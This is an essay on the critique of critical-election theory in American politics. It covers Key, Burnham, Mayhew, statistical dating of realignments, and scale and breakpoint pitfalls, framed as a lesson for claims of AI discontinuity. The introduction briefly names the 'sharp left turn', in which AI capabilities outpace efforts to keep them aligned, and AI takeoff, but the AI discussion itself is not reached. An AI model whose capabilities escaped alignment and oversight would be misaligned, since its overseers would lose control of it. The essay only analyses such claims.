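# What the critique of critical-election theory teaches about claims of discontinuity in AI

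## Critical elections and the meaning of discontinuity

Critical-election theory, also known as realignment theory, is an account of American electoral history that political scientists developed between the 1950s and the 1970s. It holds that the two main parties keep roughly the same supporters and relative strength for about a generation, until a new pattern replaces the old one over one or two elections. A critical election is one that begins such a change, and a realignment is the lasting change in party support. By about 1990, Bass could describe this in *Whither Realignment?* as the "textbook" treatment of American party history, though critics were already attacking it and David Mayhew would later write the fullest attack.

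People who study artificial intelligence (AI) make claims of a similar form, and this report discusses six of them. Three are that a model goes through abrupt phases during its training, that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and that AI progress sped up in 2024. The fourth concerns an acceleration that the company Anthropic tested for around its model Claude Mythos Preview. The last two concern the "sharp left turn", a sudden widening of AI's capabilities that efforts to keep it aligned with human aims fail to match, and the "takeoff" from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The political scientists wrote about voters and parties, not AI, so the comparison is this report's own.

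### Key's sharp and gradual realignments

The theory's founding text, V. O. Key's *A Theory of Critical Elections* (1955), is short and fairly modest. Key sought to identify one type of election, in which voters are unusually involved and the division between the parties' supporters changes in a way "both sharp and durable". His main case was the 1928 presidential election in New England, when the Democrats ran Al Smith, a Catholic from New York.

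Key first compared two places in Massachusetts. Somerville, a city of 104,000 next to Boston, was largely Catholic, with many immigrants and low incomes. Ashfield was a farming town of 860 people, mostly Protestant and born in the United States. Between 1920 and 1928 the Democratic share of the vote rose steeply in Somerville and fell in Ashfield, and the gap between them lasted through 1952. To show that the pattern was not limited to these two places, Key then averaged the thirty or so Massachusetts towns with the largest Democratic gains over the same period and compared them with a similar number at the other extreme. On a graph, the lines for the two groups separated like "opening scissors" and stayed apart.

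Key chose the towns because they had moved in opposite directions by 1928, so a gap between them was certain to appear. Only the gap's persistence counts as evidence, because his choice of towns did not guarantee that it would last another twenty-four years.

Key also checked whether his method would find a realignment in any election he applied it to. He tested it on the 1932 election in New Hampshire, using the twenty-five towns that had swung most toward the Democrats since 1928. Democratic support there rose sharply, then fairly soon fell back to about its old position relative to other towns. Citizendium's *Critical elections* recounts that Angus Campbell and his coauthors later expanded Key's single type into three, one of which is the "deviating" election, whose unusual result does not last.

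In Key's second critical election, 1896, the whole electorate dropped to what he called a "lower plateau" of Democratic support, with similar losses everywhere. In Massachusetts towns of under 1,000 people, the Democrats' average share fell from 34.0 per cent in 1892 to 14.7 per cent in 1896. In cities of 50,000 or more, it fell from 47.7 to 30.1. Between 1920 and 1928, by contrast, social groups diverged, and the smallest towns moved 2.1 points towards the Democrats while the largest cities moved 26.2. Key still put the two elections in one class because both changes were sharp and lasting.

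Key qualified his claim that the break was sharp. He wrote that the reshuffling of 1928 was perhaps the last and decisive stage of a process already under way, and he admitted that he could learn little from his technique about what kept a new alignment in place. In 1959 he devoted an article to the slower process, which he called secular (long-term) realignment. Groups of voters drift from one party to the other over many elections. Velasco (2017) reports in *Walter Dean Burnham* that Burnham, who had been Key's student, thought Key "got it right" about the causes, which Burnham took to be changes in population and in the economy.

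### From a type of election to a cycle

Key described a kind of election, and his successors turned it into a theory of how American politics changes. In *Electoral Realignments*, Mayhew (2000) credits the classic form of the theory mainly to Key and three of these successors: E. E. Schattschneider, James Sundquist and Burnham.

According to Wikisum's *Burnham*, a set of anonymous graduate-student notes, Schattschneider's *The Semisovereign People* (1960) argued that a realignment changes the roles of institutions and government policies as well as the way people vote. Sundquist's *Dynamics of the Party System* (1973, revised in 1983) concentrated on issues. In his account, a new question arises that the existing parties do not divide over, and politics reorganizes along the new line, or "cleavage". Sometimes a party dies, as the Whigs did over slavery. In other cases, the old party names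 survive but their supporters change, as *Will the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Be a Realigning Election?*, a post from the Midwest Political Science Association, explains.

Burnham gave the theory its mechanism in *Critical Elections and the Mainsprings of American Politics* (1970), which traced the breaks to a recurring tension between an economy that keeps changing and a political structure that hardly changes. He explained the mechanism most plainly in remarks from 2013 that Velasco quotes. Economic change hurts people, who turn to government for help and are blocked by organized interests. "Uncompensated demands accumulate over two or three decades", and then some event sets off an explosion. A new equilibrium forms, and the pressure starts to build again.

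The historian Jeremy Young describes the usual course of a realignment in *Is America in the Midst of a Political Realignment?*, written during the 2016 campaign. A social or economic upheaval comes first. Third parties then appear, a sign that the two main parties are failing to deal with it. At the critical election, the main parties take opposite sides on the new issue, and their positions harden in the following years. According to Wikisum, Burnham held that a protest party reaching 5 per cent of the vote marks either an approaching realignment or the midpoint of an era. His example of an approaching realignment was the Free Soil Party of 1848, which opposed the spread of slavery, and his example of a midpoint was the Socialists of 1912.

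The standard list of critical elections, the canonical calendar, has five dates:

| Critical election | Winner | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Thomas Jefferson | – |
| 1828 | Andrew Jackson | 28 |
| 1860 | Abraham Lincoln | 32 |
| 1896 | William McKinley | 36 |
| 1932 | Franklin Roosevelt | 36 |

The political scientist William Mayer gives this list, with eras of about twenty-eight to thirty-six years, in *The Cycles of Constitutional Time*, his review of a law professor's book of the same name. He says the near-regular spacing was a large part of the theory's appeal. Burnham's mechanism seemed to explain the spacing, since if demands take two or three decades to build up, realignments should come at roughly that interval. The historian Allan Lichtman's working paper *Critical Elections in Historical Perspective* (1982) similarly summed up the prevailing view that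 realignments were built into the system and were not historical accidents.

Mayer thinks instead that catastrophes, such as the Civil War or the two great depressions, cause realignments, but only when the incoming party deals with the catastrophe well. If he is right, we can't predict even roughly when the next realignment is due, whereas we could if realignments came from accumulating tension.

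### Four things "discontinuity" can mean

A discontinuity is a departure from an earlier pattern that is too large to be that pattern's ordinary variation. The word covers several different claims, and an invented example separates them. Suppose that a workshop makes 2 chairs in its first year, 4 in its second, 6 in its third and 8 in its fourth. Here are some ways it might go on, with a last row for a workshop that doubles its output from the start:

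| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Level jump | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| Short-lived surge | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Slope change | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| Smooth acceleration | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |

In a level jump, output steps up once and then resumes growing at the old rate of 2 extra chairs a year. Key's 1896 case was a level jump downwards. In a slope change, the rate itself changes permanently, here from 2 extra chairs a year to 6. Smooth acceleration involves no break, because the same doubling rule holds every year. The surge corresponds to New Hampshire in 1932, and in year five it looks exactly like the level jump. The two can be distinguished only by output in later years, so a lasting break is hard to identify while it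 is happening.

A change of kind need not appear in the table. The workshop could replace its hand tools with machines in year five and still make 10 chairs that year. Similarly, if two towns of equal size each vote 40 per cent Democratic, and at the next election one votes 60 per cent Democratic and the other 20, the party's overall share is still 40 per cent but its base has changed. That is roughly the "opening scissors" of 1928, and it is why Key had to look below the state totals to see all of it. Definitions of realignment differ on whether such a change counts. James Campbell (2006), in *Party Systems and Realignments in the United States, 1868–2004*, counts only durable and substantial shifts in the national balance between the parties, so group movements that cancel out would not qualify. Other scholars he cites define a realignment by the issues that divide the country, or by which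 groups attach themselves to which party.

The analyst's choice of scale matters too. Equal distances represent equal additions on a linear axis and equal multiplications on a logarithmic one, where the step from 2 to 4 is as tall as the step from 128 to 256. On a linear axis, the doubling workshop's first four years lie nearly flat in the bottom sixteenth of the chart, and then the line seems to take off. On a logarithmic axis, the same eight points form a straight line.

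Calculating a statistic does not correct for measuring progress on the wrong scale. The slope ratio, for example, is the rate of progress after a chosen breakpoint divided by the rate before it. If we split the doubling series at year four, the workshop adds about 4.7 chairs a year before the split and 60 a year after it, a ratio of about 13. Splitting at year two gives 21, and at year six about 8. Every breakpoint shows a large speed-up, even though output doubled at a constant rate throughout. If we count doublings instead of chairs, the ratio is 1 wherever we split the series.

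In the slope-change row, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the axis. In chairs per year, progress triples after year four. In doublings, it slows to 0.75 times its earlier rate, because output takes three years to go from 2 to 8 and four years to go from 8 to 32. The level jump in the table appears on both axes because it is large.

Neither a logarithmic nor a linear axis is neutral. A logarithmic axis suits a process that compounds, where each gain builds on the size already reached, and a linear axis suits one that adds similar amounts each time. Key addressed a version of this problem in a footnote. If one town goes from 10 to 15 per cent Democratic and another from 40 to 45, both gain 5 points, but the first has grown by 50 per cent and the second by only 12.5 per cent. He chose points, on the ground that they measure the net proportion of voters who moved. That choice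 is debatable, but he based it on the subject rather than on how the graph would look.

### Falsifiability, periodization and analyst's freedom

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The canonical calendar, read as a cycle, is falsifiable because it implies a realignment 28 to 36 years after 1932, between 1960 and 1968. Mayer recalls that many political scientists in the late 1960s did think another realignment might be close. The claim that "a realignment will come once enough tension has built up" is not falsifiable unless someone specifies beforehand how to measure the tension and how much is enough. Without that, the claim is consistent with a realignment at any date, or with none.

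Whoever divides a history into eras, which is called periodization, also decides where the breaks are. Burnham's own scheme, as Young lays it out, has a first party system running from 1790 to 1828, with no break in 1800, one of the five dates on the canonical calendar. Even a break that most scholars accept can move a little, since the Republican era that people date from 1896 could as well start with the congressional elections of 1894.

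Choices like these, of measure, data, breakpoint and model, may be called analyst's freedom when the analyst can still make them after seeing the results. Part of the problem is that this freedom makes false alarms more likely. Imagine a series with no break in it, and a statistical test that wrongly reports one 5 per cent of the time. An analyst who can pick from four measures, two kinds of axis and five breakpoints has forty tests to run. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. Real tests on the same history overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent. Even an honest analyst can report a false break by trying different options until a result looks right.

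Key's check on New Hampshire was an early, informal way to limit this freedom, since it tested whether his method would produce a realignment where he didn't think there was one. James Campbell went further by considering almost every presidential election since the Civil War as a possible starting point, to avoid favouring the famous years in advance.

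## The case against critical-election theory, and its defenders

Critics of critical-election theory can argue both that its claims are false and that its supporters kept adjusting it until no election result could count against it. These complaints are easy to confuse. They can't both apply to the same version of the theory, since a claim that has failed a test must have been testable, but the theory had several versions. Burnham's cycle made definite predictions, and Mayhew, a political scientist at Yale, argued that they were wrong. Most of the looser versions came later, when the realignment due in the 1960s did not arrive in the expected form.

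### Mayhew's tests

Mayhew sorted the theory into eleven claims in his 2000 article and fifteen in his 2002 book. According to the publisher's summary of the book, none of the fifteen holds up. Wikisum's *Mayhew*, another set of student notes whose host does not vouch for their accuracy, is milder and rates the claims' performance between mediocre and poor. Mayhew's main test cases were the elections of 1860, 1896 and 1932, a choice that favored the theory because its supporters considered these three their best examples.

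The rest of the theory depends on a division between a few elections that realign the parties and many that do not. If that division is real, large and lasting changes should follow a handful of elections and almost none should follow the rest, with little in between. According to Wikisum, Mayhew instead found a mixture of large, medium and small changes. A review of his book in the Claremont Review of Books reports that he thought 1896 highly overrated and made a case for 1874–76, 1912, 1920 and 1948, none of which is on the standard list of realignments. Campbell says that 1932 is the only realignment Mayhew accepts. Mayhew granted that 1860 was enormously important, but he thought that a civil war and the country's worst depression were too extreme to be the basis for a general theory of elections.

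When changes come in all sizes, the number of critical elections depends on where an analyst draws the line between critical and ordinary ones. This also undermines the claim that realignments come about every thirty years, because the gaps between critical elections depend on which elections count as critical. If we start from 1860, drop 1896 and add Mayhew's candidates, the dates are 1860, 1874, 1912, 1920, 1932 and 1948. The gaps are then 14, 38, 8, 12 and 16 years, whereas the canonical dates are evenly spaced.

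A believer in the cycle can make the pattern look neater in the same way. Chapin (2002), in *Post 9/11, politics as usual*, a column for the news agency UPI, marvelled that realignments had come exactly 36 years apart, in 1824, 1860, 1896, 1932 and 1968. His list leaves out 1800, uses 1824 instead of the standard 1828, and includes 1968, which scholars dispute.

Mayhew also rejected Burnham's mechanism of accumulating demands. According to Wikisum's summary, he thought Burnham looked too far back for causes, and that recent events often explain changes in party loyalty better than old tensions or new cleavages do. "A scandal, a fancy, a blunder, a depression, or a world war", he wrote, may swing voters. Such events often raise valence issues, on which nearly all voters want the same thing, such as prosperity or honest government, and choose the party they think will manage it better.

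The 1928 election helps test whether tension was building before the New Deal. The Republican Herbert Hoover won 58 per cent of the vote, and his party had majorities of 100 seats in the House and 17 in the Senate afterwards. Mayer sees no reason to think that the Republicans would have done much worse in 1930 and 1932 without the Depression. Yet Key found that New England's cities moved sharply towards the Democrats in the same election. So the build-up that Burnham described may well have been real in Massachusetts, but it doesn't explain why the Republicans lost nationally four years later.

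The theory's supporters also thought critical elections mattered because of what followed in Washington. In their account, aroused voters turn out in unusual numbers, and the winners then make major changes in policy that redistribute wealth or power. These are Mayhew's verdicts as Wikisum gives them:

| Prediction | 1860 | 1896 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual voter concern and turnout | Modest support | Modest support | No |
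| Major changes in policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Redistributive policy | Yes | No | Yes |

Only 1860 passes all three tests. In 1896 voters were somewhat more engaged than usual but policy changed little, while in 1932 policy changed a lot but voters were not unusually engaged. Mayhew also found little ideological polarization in 1932, and he doubted that 1896 began an era of business dominance, because business was already doing well.

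Large changes in policy have also come without a realignment. In *Partisan Regimes in American Politics*, Polsky (2011) notes that the government made major changes in the 1960s although no new party coalition had taken power, and that the reforms of the Progressive era, in the early twentieth century, cut across party lines.

Some evidence supports critical-election theory. Bass describes a 1988 book by David Brady on the House of Representatives during the Civil War era, the 1890s and the New Deal. Brady argued that all three periods brought sharp turnover on committees and rapidly rising party-line voting, which made big policy changes possible. He also showed how modest shifts in the vote could have such effects. If a party has between 45 and 50 per cent of the vote in 40 of 100 districts, a gain of slightly more than 5 points everywhere wins it all 40. If only 4 districts are that close,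 the same gain wins 4. In the Civil War era and the 1890s, many seats in the Midwest and Northeast were close, so relatively small Republican gains turned both regions into strongholds. By the 1930s fewer seats were competitive, and realigning the House took a massive shift in the vote.

Brady's result supports the theory's claims about policy but weakens the link to voters, because it means a sharp break in government need not reflect one in public opinion. Lichtman's *Critical Elections in Historical Perspective* had raised a related doubt in 1982. It compared the realignments of the 1890s and 1930s and found that voters had not moved as the theory predicted in either. The two episodes also differed enough that he questioned whether one theory could cover both.

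### Explaining the missing realignment

The theory's standard calendar predicted another realignment by 1968. Republicans won five of the six presidential elections from 1968 to 1988, but they held the Senate for only six of those years and never won the House. The simplest conclusion is that the prediction failed. Some scholars looked instead for a different sort of realignment, and *From Realignment to Dealignment* (Luconi 1999) describes how they "tried to rescue" at least the theory's framework.

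Scholars of realignment already had many labels for elections. Angus Campbell and his coauthors called an election "maintaining" if the majority party won, "deviating" if it lost, and "reinstating" if it returned to power after losing. Gerald Pomper added "converting" elections, such as 1896, which strengthened the party that was already ahead. Together with realigning elections, these cover nearly every possible result. That is harmless if someone specifies how many later elections will decide which label applies. But observers tended not to wait, and *Party Realignment in the United States and Britain* (1985), a review article, says that "eager but premature prophets" had announced a realignment at almost every election.

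Key's secular realignment raises a similar difficulty. If sudden change counts as critical realignment and slow change counts as secular realignment, only an absence of lasting change would be evidence against the two ideas together. But Key did not invent secular realignment as an excuse, since he proposed it before any realignment was overdue. It also describes the South fairly well. By Campbell's figures, Republicans held 6 of 104 southern House seats in 1960, 38 of 107 in 1980 and 66 of 105 in 2004. In *Development of the American Elections*, a 2020 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Caughey concludes that the party coalitions did eventually realign, but slowly. This is good evidence for secular realignment, and it counts against the theory of sharp breaks.

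Other scholars proposed that voters were leaving the parties altogether, which they called dealignment. This idea could be tested, and the evidence did not support it especially well. Luconi prefers it to realignment, but he reports that the share of voters who called themselves independents was 38 per cent in both 1978 and 1992, and fell to 33 per cent in 1996. He also cites Larry Bartels's estimate that party loyalty influenced the presidential vote almost 80 per cent more in 1996 than in 1972.

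Burnham went further and argued that the decline of party loyalty between 1968 and 1972 was itself the realignment. If a loss of durable support counts as a realignment, it is hard to think of a large change in voting that wouldn't count. In *Realignment and Party Revival*, Paulson similarly argues that the most profound realignment in American history took place between 1964 and 1972, and that political scientists generally missed it because it was mainly ideological and not partisan enough for most people to recognize.

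Some scholars more cautiously proposed that the realignment was "split-level" or "two-tier", with Republicans controlling the presidency and Democrats controlling Congress. This fitted the 1970s and 1980s, but in the 1990s the parties swapped places. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, won the presidency in 1992 and 1996, and Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, 1996 and 1998.

In 1985 John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina raised the possibility of a realignment with "lags so great that they are not yet apparent". On its own, that suggestion is compatible with any election result. James Campbell later offered an explanation for the lag. In his account of a "staggered" realignment, Republicans made lasting gains in presidential elections from 1968 but in congressional elections only from 1994, mainly because the South barely had a Republican Party. In 1968 only 13 per cent of southern state legislators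 were Republicans, so the party had few experienced candidates for Congress. In 1984 the Republican presidential candidate carried 43 southern House districts in which no Republican was running for the House. By 1992 a third of the legislators were Republicans, and in that year and in 1996 the party had a House candidate in every southern district that its presidential candidate carried.

We can check these facts separately from the election results they are meant to explain, and they could have turned out otherwise, so Campbell's addition is much better than an unspecified lag. But his delay lasted 26 years, almost as long as the shortest era on the canonical calendar. If a single realignment can take that long, little remains of the contrast between brief upheavals and long stable eras.

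Dong (2016), in *Re-Conceptualizing Realignment Theory*, shows how many objections an addition to the theory can accommodate. She proposes "Electorate Issue Cycles", in which voters' priorities change before the realigning election, "whether by a matter of months or by decades", because party leaders and electoral rules can keep voters from getting what they want. Dong believes this could explain most or all of the complaints against the theory. It probably could, but only because it is compatible with so many outcomes. If no realignment happens, either voters have not changed their priorities or they have changed them and politicians are blocking the result. Opinion surveys might distinguish the two, but someone would have to decide beforehand how to measure priorities and how long the delay can be.

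Several critics came close to calling the theory unfalsifiable, but the complaints that later writers report are somewhat weaker, since a concept can be useless or muddled and still make claims that someone could refute. Everett Carll Ladd compared realignment to *Waiting for Godot* in the title of a 1990 essay, and the subtitle referred to its "uselessness" for understanding contemporary change. According to Bass, Edward Carmines and James Stimson found the concept oversimplified and imprecise, and thought it futile to repair it with "incomplete" or "hollow" realignments. Campbell names them among the scholars who abandoned the term, along with Joel Silbey and Byron Shafer, who edited a 1991 volume called *The End of Realignment?*. He attributes this to confusion over definitions.

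The stronger charge seems fair against Burnham's realignment without parties and against lags of unspecified length. It is unfair to dealignment and to the split-level realignment, which the elections of the 1990s contradicted. The theory was hard to refute mainly because it had so many versions. When events ruled one out, supporters could turn to another.

### Realignments announced too early

Caughey notes that since the 1960s observers have asked about almost every election whether it was a realignment. Kevin Phillips gave the most influential early answer in *The Emerging Republican Majority* (1969), which saw Richard Nixon's victory in 1968 as the start of a conservative majority of white southerners, white fundamentalist Protestants and suburbanites. Republicans did win most presidential elections for the next two decades, but Democrats won both houses of Congress in 1972, even though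 Nixon won re-election overwhelmingly, and they took back the presidency in 1976. Phillips later argued that the Watergate scandal had interrupted the realignment. The 1985 review article cites work by Stanley Kelley that contradicts Phillips.

In 1974 Lanny Davis, a Democratic operative, published *The Emerging Democratic Majority*. He expected women, racial minorities, the student left and liberal suburbanites to carry his party into a new era. Six years later Ronald Reagan beat Jimmy Carter decisively, and Republicans won control of the Senate.

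People can also dismiss a claim of realignment too soon. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, the activist Grover Norquist argued that the conservative majority of 1968 had finally reached every level of government. Luconi, writing in 1999, thought that Clinton's re-election and the Republicans' loss of five House seats in 1998 had discredited this claim. Yet by Mayer's count, the Republicans won the House in ten of the fourteen elections from 1994 to 2020. Norquist was wrong about the presidency, but the Republican gains in the House lasted longer than Luconi expected.

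Chapin's 36-year interval put the next realignment in 2004, which makes his forecast one of the few with a clear date. Karl Rove, George W. Bush's chief strategist, hoped Bush would be a new McKinley at the head of a lasting Republican majority, although if Mayhew was right about 1896, McKinley's victory was a poor model. Bush won a second term in 2004 and his party kept Congress, but the Democrats took both houses in 2006 and the presidency in 2008. In a blog post, *Karl Rove*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan quotes Matthew Yglesias's observation that Rove's talk of realignment was more than bluster and influenced what the administration did. By then, Nyhan says, political scientists no longer took the theory seriously.

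John Judis and Ruy Teixeira reused Davis's title in 2002, with better data. They thought professionals, women and minorities, together with enough of the white working class, would probably give the Democrats a stable majority by 2010. Twenty states and the District of Columbia had voted Democratic in 1992, 1996 and 2000, and together they had 267 electoral votes, three short of a majority. The Claremont reviewer objected that anyone can assemble a majority on paper, and that Clinton's victories might have depended on his unusual skill at holding such a coalition together.

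For a while Judis and Teixeira seemed right. Barack Obama won decisively in 2008, with large majorities in Congress, and the columnist Harold Meyerson called it "a genuinely realigning election". Judis called it the culmination of a realignment that had begun in the 1990s. But in 2010, the year by which he and Teixeira had expected a stable majority, the Republicans regained all the ground they had lost in the House. The Democrats lost heavily again in the 2014 midterms, and in 2016 they lost the presidency.

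In the 2020 book that Mayer reviewed, the law professor Jack Balkin forecast another Democratic era. Mayer was sceptical, and doubted that Donald Trump's personal failings would hurt the Republicans for long unless they again nominated Trump, or nominated one of his children. They nominated Trump again, and he won in 2024. Commentators then asked whether a Republican realignment had begun.

It is too early to say, and the 2026 midterms can't settle the matter. Luconi notes that between 1934 and 1998 midterms always hurt the president's party, so we would expect such a loss with or without a realignment. Midterms are also a poor guide to the next presidential election. The Democrats lost the House under Clinton in 1994 and under Obama in 2010, but both presidents won re-election two years later.

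### What the defenders keep

Defenders of the theory have a fair complaint about how critics describe it. Campbell points out that critics treat realignments as single-election events, although Key, Sundquist and others repeatedly said that they take place over several years. This answers Carmines and Stimson, who had objected that the theory unrealistically required overnight change. It does not answer the objections about the thirty-year cycle or the missing policy changes of the 1890s. Allowing realignments to take several years also makes it more important to set a time limit in advance.

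The Claremont reviewer thought Mayhew had been too sweeping. The theory's supporters agreed on only some of the fifteen claims, and many of the others came from one or a few scholars, so it might have been fairer to test a smaller core. The reviewer added that Mayhew paid little attention to 1800, when Jefferson's victory signaled the end of the Federalist Party, and that we can still rank elections by importance even if they do not divide neatly into two types. These points are reasonable, but any core would surely include the division into two types and the regular timing, and Mayhew rejected both. A ranking is also a much weaker idea than a theory of rare breaks between stable eras.

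Peter Nardulli (1995), in *The Concept of a Critical Realignment, Electoral Behavior, and Political Change*, offers a better defence. He agrees that realignment theory deserved to fall from favour as a general account of political change. But in presidential elections from 1828 to 1984, he found abrupt shifts of 40 to 50 points in parts of the country, which lasted for decades. He concludes that critical realignments are real but subnational, and that they vary in form. Luconi replies that American politics has become more national, and that differences between states shrank sharply after 1970. This is a reason to doubt that regional breaks will matter as much in future, but it does not count against the past breaks that Nardulli found.

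Carmines and Stimson also kept part of Key's idea, though they rejected the term. They argued that race came to divide the parties through a pattern they called "dynamic growth", which combines features of critical and secular realignment. Before the early 1960s, racial issues did not divide voters by party. In 1964 the Democrats embraced racial liberalism and the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who moved their party towards racial conservatism. Race kept defining the parties long after it had faded from presidential campaigns.

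Political scientists also disagree about whether to divide history into eras at all. Elizabeth Sanders's *In Defense of Realignment and Regimes: Why We Need Periodization* (2005) is a reply to Mayhew. Mayhew did not reject periodization outright, and his *Suggested Guidelines for Periodization* (2005), in the same volume of *Polity*, offers five guidelines for dividing American political history into periods. Caughey argues that eras help to organize facts, pick out the most significant ones, and draw attention to the most important causes of change. He adds that eras, like maps, can also hide things. He suggests giving each subject, such as taxation, immigration policy or the right to vote, its own periods instead of using one set for all of them.

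Polsky tries to keep the eras without the rest of the theory. He concedes that realignment theory "now seems indefensible as a general framework" and proposes "partisan regimes" instead. In a regime, a party coalition challenges the established order, wins effective control of national government, changes policy for a short time and then mostly protects its gains. This can happen without a realignment of voters, and Polsky gives the main role to party leaders who exploit a crisis. He presents the regime as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model for comparing cases, and uses history to illustrate it, not prove it.

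We should judge a scheme like Polsky's by whether it helps historians notice and compare things, since it does not predict when the next regime will begin. Chapin, by contrast, built his eras from dates that scholars had chosen to organize the past, adjusted the dates until they were evenly spaced, and then used the spacing to forecast an election.

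## Statistical searches for the dates of realignments

Chapin could move his dates because he chose them by his own judgment alone. Several political scientists have tried to limit that freedom by defining what a realignment should look like in the election returns, then searching the returns for years that fit. Most agree on the early 1930s, but they agree much less on the other dates.

### Averages before and after

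Burnham made an early attempt to date realignments statistically in his 1970 book. As Campbell describes it, Burnham took ten presidential elections in a row, treated the first five as the old era and the last five as the new one, and measured how the national vote had changed between them. He then moved the window along by one election and repeated the measurement. A set of student notes, adambrown.info's *Critical elections and the mainsprings of American politics*, lists two indicators he used: a "discontinuity variable" and a t-test on the two averages. The t-statistic is the difference between the averages divided by the difference that chance alone would typically produce, and a value above about 2 usually counts as significant.

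The notes single out cuts at 1854, which falls between the presidential elections of 1852 and 1856, and at 1874. The 1874 cut is awkward because the canonical calendar includes no election from the 1870s. Burnham did refer to "the realignment of 1874–76", though according to Campbell he did so only in passing.

A single comparison of averages can't distinguish a jump from a steady climb. Suppose a party wins 48 per cent of the vote, then 49, then 50, and so on up to 57. Its average is 50 over the first five elections and 55 over the last five, which gives a t-statistic of 5. Now suppose it wins 50, 52, 48, 51 and 49 per cent, and then 55, 53, 57, 54 and 56. The averages and the spread within each half are unchanged, so the t-statistic is still 5, but this time the vote jumped between the fifth and sixth elections. Sliding the ten-election window along a longer series helps to distinguish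 the two patterns. The statistic falls as the window moves away from the date of a jump, but stays at 5 throughout a steady climb, making every election look critical.

Campbell replaced the window with a regression on the whole series of elections from 1868 to 2004, 35 for president and 69 for the House. He gave each supposed era its own average and tested whether neighbouring averages differed. For the House, he also controlled for the fact that a party tends to gain seats when its presidential candidate wins and lose seats at the next midterm.

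The result for 1896 depends on whether 1912 is included. With every election included, the Democrats' average share of the two-party presidential vote fell by about 4 points after 1892, and the t-statistic is only 1.19. If we leave out 1912, the fall is 6.3 points and the t-statistic is 2.18, which is significant. The Republicans split in 1912, and Theodore Roosevelt, running as a Progressive, finished ahead of the official Republican candidate. The two-party share excludes Roosevelt's votes. Campbell's averages imply that the Democrats' share that year was about 64 per cent, compared with an average of 43 per cent in the era's other eight elections.

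Campbell excluded 1912 because a robust form of regression identified it as having undue influence on the result, and there is an obvious historical reason to treat that election as unusual. The Republican gain in House seats from 1894 is also significant without any exclusions. So I would not call the 1896 shift an artefact, but it disappears when we put back one election out of sixteen, which makes it weaker than the calendar of realignments suggests.

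Campbell then compared each canonical date with up to ten alternatives: eight start dates 4, 8, 12 or 16 years earlier or later, no realignment, and a merely deviating election. The dates 1900 and 1904 fit the presidential vote slightly better than 1896 did, and 1908 was also significant. Campbell still preferred 1896 because it came first, the differences were not statistically significant, and the House results pointed to 1894. His choice is sensible, but the returns alone would not have led him to 1896.

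The House results date the realignment more precisely. Only 1894 showed a significant shift, of 7.6 per cent of the seats, and starting the new era in 1898 instead reduced the shift to 4.4 per cent. The 1894 election also fits two of the traditional categories, because Campbell estimates that it gave the Republicans a temporary gain of about 14 per cent of the seats and a lasting gain of almost 7 per cent.

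When he added a realignment in 1874, the estimated shift in 1894 grew to 12.7 per cent of the seats, because the earlier era no longer included the Republican landslides of 1868 and 1872. The date chosen for one break can therefore change the estimated size of the next. The Democrats' share of House seats rose from about 30 per cent in 1872 to 63 per cent in 1874, but that rise may owe more to the end of Reconstruction in the South than to voters changing their minds, and the matching shift in the presidential vote is not significant.

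The break of 1930–32 is much clearer. The Democrats gained 10.5 points in the presidential vote and 16.4 per cent of House seats. If the regression leaves out this realignment, it explains none of the variation in the presidential vote. By contrast, the size of the 1968 shift depends on which other elections count as exceptions. Campbell puts the Republican gain at 4.6 points if 1972 is treated as a deviating election, and at 8.5 points if Eisenhower's victories in 1952 and 1956 are instead. The shift is significant in both cases, but an analyst who wanted a larger or smaller realignment could defend either choice.

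### Hidden regimes

Jones, Kim and Startz (2003), in *A Markov Switching Model of Congressional Partisan Regimes*, modeled House elections without supplying any dates for realignments. They assumed that at each election the House is in one of two hidden states, a Republican regime or a Democratic one, each with its own average share of seats. After every election, the regime either continues or switches, with a fixed probability. The model also lets ordinary short-term effects carry over from one election to the next. Jones and colleagues then looked for the averages and probabilities that made the results from 1854 to 2002 most likely.

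They estimated that a Republican regime has an 85.4 per cent chance of surviving to the next election and a Democratic one a 94.1 per cent chance. Suppose we are 90 per cent sure that the last election took place in a Republican regime. Before we see the next result, the probability that it will come from a Republican regime is 0.9 × 0.854 + 0.1 × 0.059, or about 77 per cent. A strong Republican result raises that figure and a weak one lowers it. The final estimates use later elections as well as earlier ones, so a single odd result followed by a return to normal rarely counts as a switch. The model therefore treats the Republican majorities of 1946 and 1952 as deviations within a Democratic era.

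On these estimates, Republicans can expect 60 per cent of House seats in a Republican regime and 42 per cent in a Democratic one. Republican regimes ran from about 1860 to 1872, from 1894 to about 1906, and from about 1918 to 1928. The next switch to the Democrats came in 1930, when the Republicans still won a tiny House majority.

Jones and colleagues name 1874, 1894, 1930 and, with less confidence, 1994 as the critical elections. Their model also detected a switch to the Democrats before the First World War and a switch back during it. They treat this period as an "interlude" because it was short and followed from the Republican split. They may be right, but this is a historian's judgment added to the statistical result, and it removes two breaks that do not fit the usual account of realignments.

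The two-state model put the Republican majorities after 1994 in a Democratic regime. Jones and colleagues found this hard to believe, so they added a third state. They expected it to be a balanced regime that appeared late in the twentieth century, but it was a "leaning Republican" regime that also covered earlier periods. They suspect that its earlier appearances are an artefact but think its appearance in 1994 is important. They say they can't tell with any certainty whether 1994 was a realignment.

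The Senate results are a useful check on the 1930 date. A model with two regimes, fitted to Senate elections from 1914 on, produced a strongly Democratic period during the Depression and a mildly Democratic one at all other times. It therefore classed the 1920s as mildly Democratic, which makes little sense. A model with three regimes produced a Republican period until 1928, a strongly Democratic one from 1930, and a mildly Democratic one after 1936.

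A switching model can represent lasting change only as an abrupt switch between regimes. Jones and colleagues rejected an alternative in which each election's regime is independent of the previous one, which is good evidence that party advantages persist. It does not show that they begin abruptly, because gradual changes would persist too.

### Cycles without breaks

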